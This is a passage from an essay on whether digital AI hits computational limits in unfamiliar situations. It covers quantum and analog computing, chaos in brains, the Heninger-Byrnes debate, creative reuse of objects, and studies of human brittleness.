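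Most specialists believe that quantum computers cannot solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Nobody has proved this, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Quantum computers can in theory factor large numbers quickly, but most specialists think factoring is easier than the NP-hard problems, so this is not evidence against the belief. If quantum computers do have this limit, a critic who thinks that unfamiliar situations require NP-hard search should expect them to fail as digital computers do, only on somewhat larger problems.

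Small experiments have shown that quantum methods can help a learning agent. *Machine learning on an ion trap quantum processor* describes an agent that used a Grover-like algorithm on two qubits to decide quadratically faster than comparable ordinary agents. If one in 10,000 candidate actions were worth taking, such an agent would find one in about 100 steps instead of about 10,000. In 2021, another team used single particles of light. Optics & Photonics News' *AI Gets a Quantum Speed Up* reports that in 165 runs, a strategy that alternated quantum and ordinary steps learned faster at first than a purely ordinary one. Neither experiment tested how an agent handles situations outside its training.

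### Learning from quantum data

Quantum computers might also help digital AI instead of replacing it. Some molecules are too complicated for ordinary computers to simulate accurately, such as FeMoco, part of the enzyme that some bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into a form plants can use. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* suggests that the main obstacle for AI here may be a lack of training data, and that a quantum computer could supply the data. The properties of a physical system often change smoothly as its settings change, so a model that has learned from enough examples can predict new cases efficiently. Developers would need the quantum computer to produce the examples, but they could run the trained model on ordinary chips.

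Some quantum processes are hard for ordinary computers to imitate but produce nothing that an AI could predict. In 2024 a Google chip took minutes to produce a sample of results that would take the best ordinary computers 10^25 years. But the results look random, and a second run produces a list that seems unrelated to the first.

Quantum Frontiers also sets out when a trained model might still need a quantum computer to make its predictions. A quantum computer must be able to calculate the quantity efficiently, and some quantum process must be able to check the answer. The calculation must also be hard for ordinary computers in typical cases. Google has used a quantum chip to calculate one such quantity, a measure of how disturbances spread through a quantum system. It is not known how common such quantities are in nature. They could limit what digital AI can predict about matter, but nobody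 has shown that recognising a construction zone or understanding a new game involves one.

Spiropulu and Neven also hope that quantum computers will reduce the computation needed for training. They say ordinary training takes t × n² steps for n examples and t passes through the data, and describe a proposed quantum method that would take n + t × log n. With a trillion examples and ten passes, the number of steps would fall from 10^25 to about 10^12. The method needs a kind of quantum memory that nobody has built on a large scale. It would also speed up a task whose steps grow polynomially, as the square of the number of examples, rather than exponentially.

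### Noise in analog machines

In theory, the continuous voltages in an analog machine could give it enormous power. If a machine could do exact arithmetic, including rounding down, on numbers of any length in a single step, it could solve NP-hard problems in polynomial time. Squaring a number roughly doubles its digits, so after 100 squarings it could have about 2^100 digits, enough to record the result of every setting of 100 switches. Each further operation would process all of those results at once.

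No physical voltage can hold so many digits. In a capacitor of the size used in chips, the random motion of electrons at room temperature typically shifts the voltage by about 0.00006 volts. Across a range of one volt, this leaves about 16,000 distinguishable levels, or 14 bits. Each extra bit requires halving the noise, which takes a capacitor four times as large, so 20 more bits would need a capacitor about a trillion times as large. Averaging repeated readings scales just as badly, because halving the error takes four times as many readings. A digital machine gets the same extra precision by storing 20 more bits.

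The exponential growth is thus in size or energy instead of time. Quantum computers don't fail in the same way, because they can correct small errors, but this correction requires extra qubits and time.

Other analog methods use a physical process to search. For example, a film of soapy water between two glass plates tends to shrink, so it can be used to look for the shortest network connecting a set of pegs, which is an NP-hard problem. Aaronson tried this and reported in 2005 that, with more than a few pegs, the film could settle into a shape that no small movement would shorten, even though a shorter network existed. Search programs on digital computers get stuck in the same way.

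Analog chips may still use much less energy for some tasks, including running neural networks, which tolerate imprecise numbers. But greater efficiency, like faster hardware, helps little if the computation required grows as 2^n. Even Conrad conceded that his proposed molecular device could not avoid this kind of growth.

### Chaos in the brain

People cope with many new situations, so the brain may seem the best evidence that something escapes the limit. Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, doubted that digital computers could match it. In *My Current Thoughts on the AI Strategic Landscape*, he listed responding well to completely novel situations among the human abilities that are especially hard for AI. He pointed out that engineers shield bits from microscopic randomness, while the brain has no such shield. Its behaviour may therefore be chaotic,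 meaning that tiny differences grow until they change what the whole system does. He also noted that researchers had not managed to emulate the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons.

Chaos does make prediction exponentially harder the further ahead it reaches. If a small difference doubles every tenth of a second, a forecast from measurements accurate to one part in a million will fail after about two seconds. Measurements a million times as accurate would add only two seconds. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that such limits apply even to a machine with unlimited computing power. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) adds that some features of human brains seem to be unpredictable in this way.

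The AI researcher Steven Byrnes replied to Heninger that predicting a particular brain is different from matching its abilities. He argued that people can learn to design rockets because their brains run algorithms that are good at learning. Chaos does not explain why those algorithms work, though it may be a side effect of them. If an algorithm needs randomness, a random number generator can provide it. Byrnes also pointed out that human ancestors never had to design rockets, so the ability must come from general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur and that things are made of other things. A learning method based on such assumptions need not be impossibly complicated.

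Heninger answered that neurons might be like quantum computers, which ordinary computers can imitate only with a very large amount of computation. Byrnes agreed that this was coherent, since neurons might happen to be very fast at some calculation that intelligence needs, but he saw no reason to believe it. He added that mathematicians knew slow ways to factor numbers long before anyone proposed a quantum computer. By the same reasoning, if digital AI lacked only the right hardware, researchers should already know a method for general intelligence that was merely too slow on ordinary chips.

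Heninger thought we lacked both the method and suitable hardware. He found it plausible that at least some of the brain's abilities depended on its structure, and noted that nobody had yet built a similar intelligence on a computer. His argument has been weaker since 2026, when digital systems solved famous mathematical problems and unfamiliar games without imitating neurons in detail. It may still hold for other abilities, such as acting sensibly on a crowded street.

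In *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson replied to Penrose, who argues that human understanding cannot be an algorithm. Aaronson thinks that anyone who claims the brain can do things digital computers can't must name a physical property that makes the difference. Being parallel, highly interconnected or able to learn isn't enough, because digital computers can be all of these. He credits Penrose with being almost alone in trying to name such a property, but sees no evidence that brains can solve NP-hard problems efficiently, let alone problems that no computer can solve.

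### Finding new uses for things

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman reach a similar conclusion without appealing to physics or to the amount of computation that search requires. They argue that general intelligence depends on noticing new uses for things. A screwdriver can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a message on a wall. No one can list all its uses in advance or deduce the next use from the earlier ones. They conclude that algorithms cannot discover such uses, and that only organisms can.

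Probably nobody can make a complete list. But a program can produce things that nobody has listed, just as a short set of grammatical rules can generate endless sentences. In 2019 OpenAI trained simulated players to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. After many games, the seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box to the hiders' shelter, a use of boxes that the researchers had not planned for.

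Roli and his colleagues could reply that the simulation fixed the objects and the laws of motion in advance, so the players only recombined what was already there. Heninger makes a similar distinction between recombining existing options and creating new kinds of option. But people who find a new use for a screwdriver don't change the laws of physics either. The use is new relative to their earlier ideas, as it was for the seekers. A more convincing objection is that the simulated players needed an enormous amount of practice to discover something a child might notice in an afternoon. That objection is about efficiency and doesn't show that algorithms can't make such discoveries.

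### How robust are people?

The comparison with brains assumes that people are robust in unfamiliar situations, and they often are. People with no preparation solved all the ARC-AGI-3 games when leading models scored below 1%. But Gildert herself told Orban that old habits can lead people to make wrong decisions in a new environment, and experiments have found some dramatic failures.

In 1954 researchers at the University of Illinois tested 20 pilots who had no experience of flying by instruments. When the pilots could no longer see outside, as in cloud, all 20 lost control of the aircraft, after an average of 178 seconds. Their sense of balance, which works well on the ground, misled them about which way the plane was turning. The pilots were brittle in the same sense as trained models are, and the usual remedy in both cases is training.

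Expertise can be just as narrow. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed in 1973 that a chess master could remember most of a position from a real game after seeing it for five seconds, while a beginner remembered only a few pieces. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did hardly better than the beginner. In a 2013 experiment by Trafton Drew and colleagues, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. Twenty of them missed a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth.

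A small change can also disable a familiar skill. The engineer Destin Sandlin tried to ride a bicycle altered so that turning the handlebars left steered it right. He understood the change at once but took about eight months to learn to ride the bicycle, whereas a program would only need to change the sign of its steering command. This is only one person's experience.

How well machines compare with people depends on the task. In 2021 Robert Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 52 image models on distorted or unusual pictures. Older networks did much worse than people, but the best models, most of them trained on very large datasets, matched or beat people on most of the tests. These models still tended to get different pictures wrong than people did. The people saw each picture only briefly, so they might have done better with more time.

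Despite these examples, people may still be less brittle than machines. They usually know when they are confused, can ask for help and often learn a new game within minutes. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes that many human drivers would presumably have avoided. But people start with decades of experience, so many situations that are new to a machine are partly familiar to them.

### Thinking has to be cheap

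Some cognitive scientists hold that human thought must be tractable. Van Rooij, whose theorem about learning human-like behaviour is meant to rule out human-level AI in practice, defended a version of this view in 2008. She argued that a theory cannot correctly describe how people think if it requires the mind to solve an intractable problem in general.

A rough calculation supports this. By a generous estimate, 10^15 signals cross the synapses of a human brain each second. If every signal tested one setting of the lamp's switches, a brain would test about 2.5 × 10^24 settings in 80 years, enough to try every setting of 81 switches. In the one second a driver might take to react to a strange obstacle, it could try every setting of only about 50 switches.

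The brain could still solve some hard problems quickly if their difficulty came from a small part of them. Suppose a decision involves n facts, of which k interact in complicated ways, and takes 2^k × n steps. With 1,000 facts, it takes about a million steps if ten of them interact and about 10^21 if 60 do. Van Rooij argued that people may be able to solve such problems when k is small. People and machines that used such a method would do well in many new situations but fail when too many facts interacted.

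If people respond sensibly to something new within a second, they must be using a method that needs no exponential search, at least in that case. A digital computer could run the same method, possibly using much more energy, unless the method depends on physical processes that it would need exponential time to simulate. Nobody has yet identified such a process in human thought.
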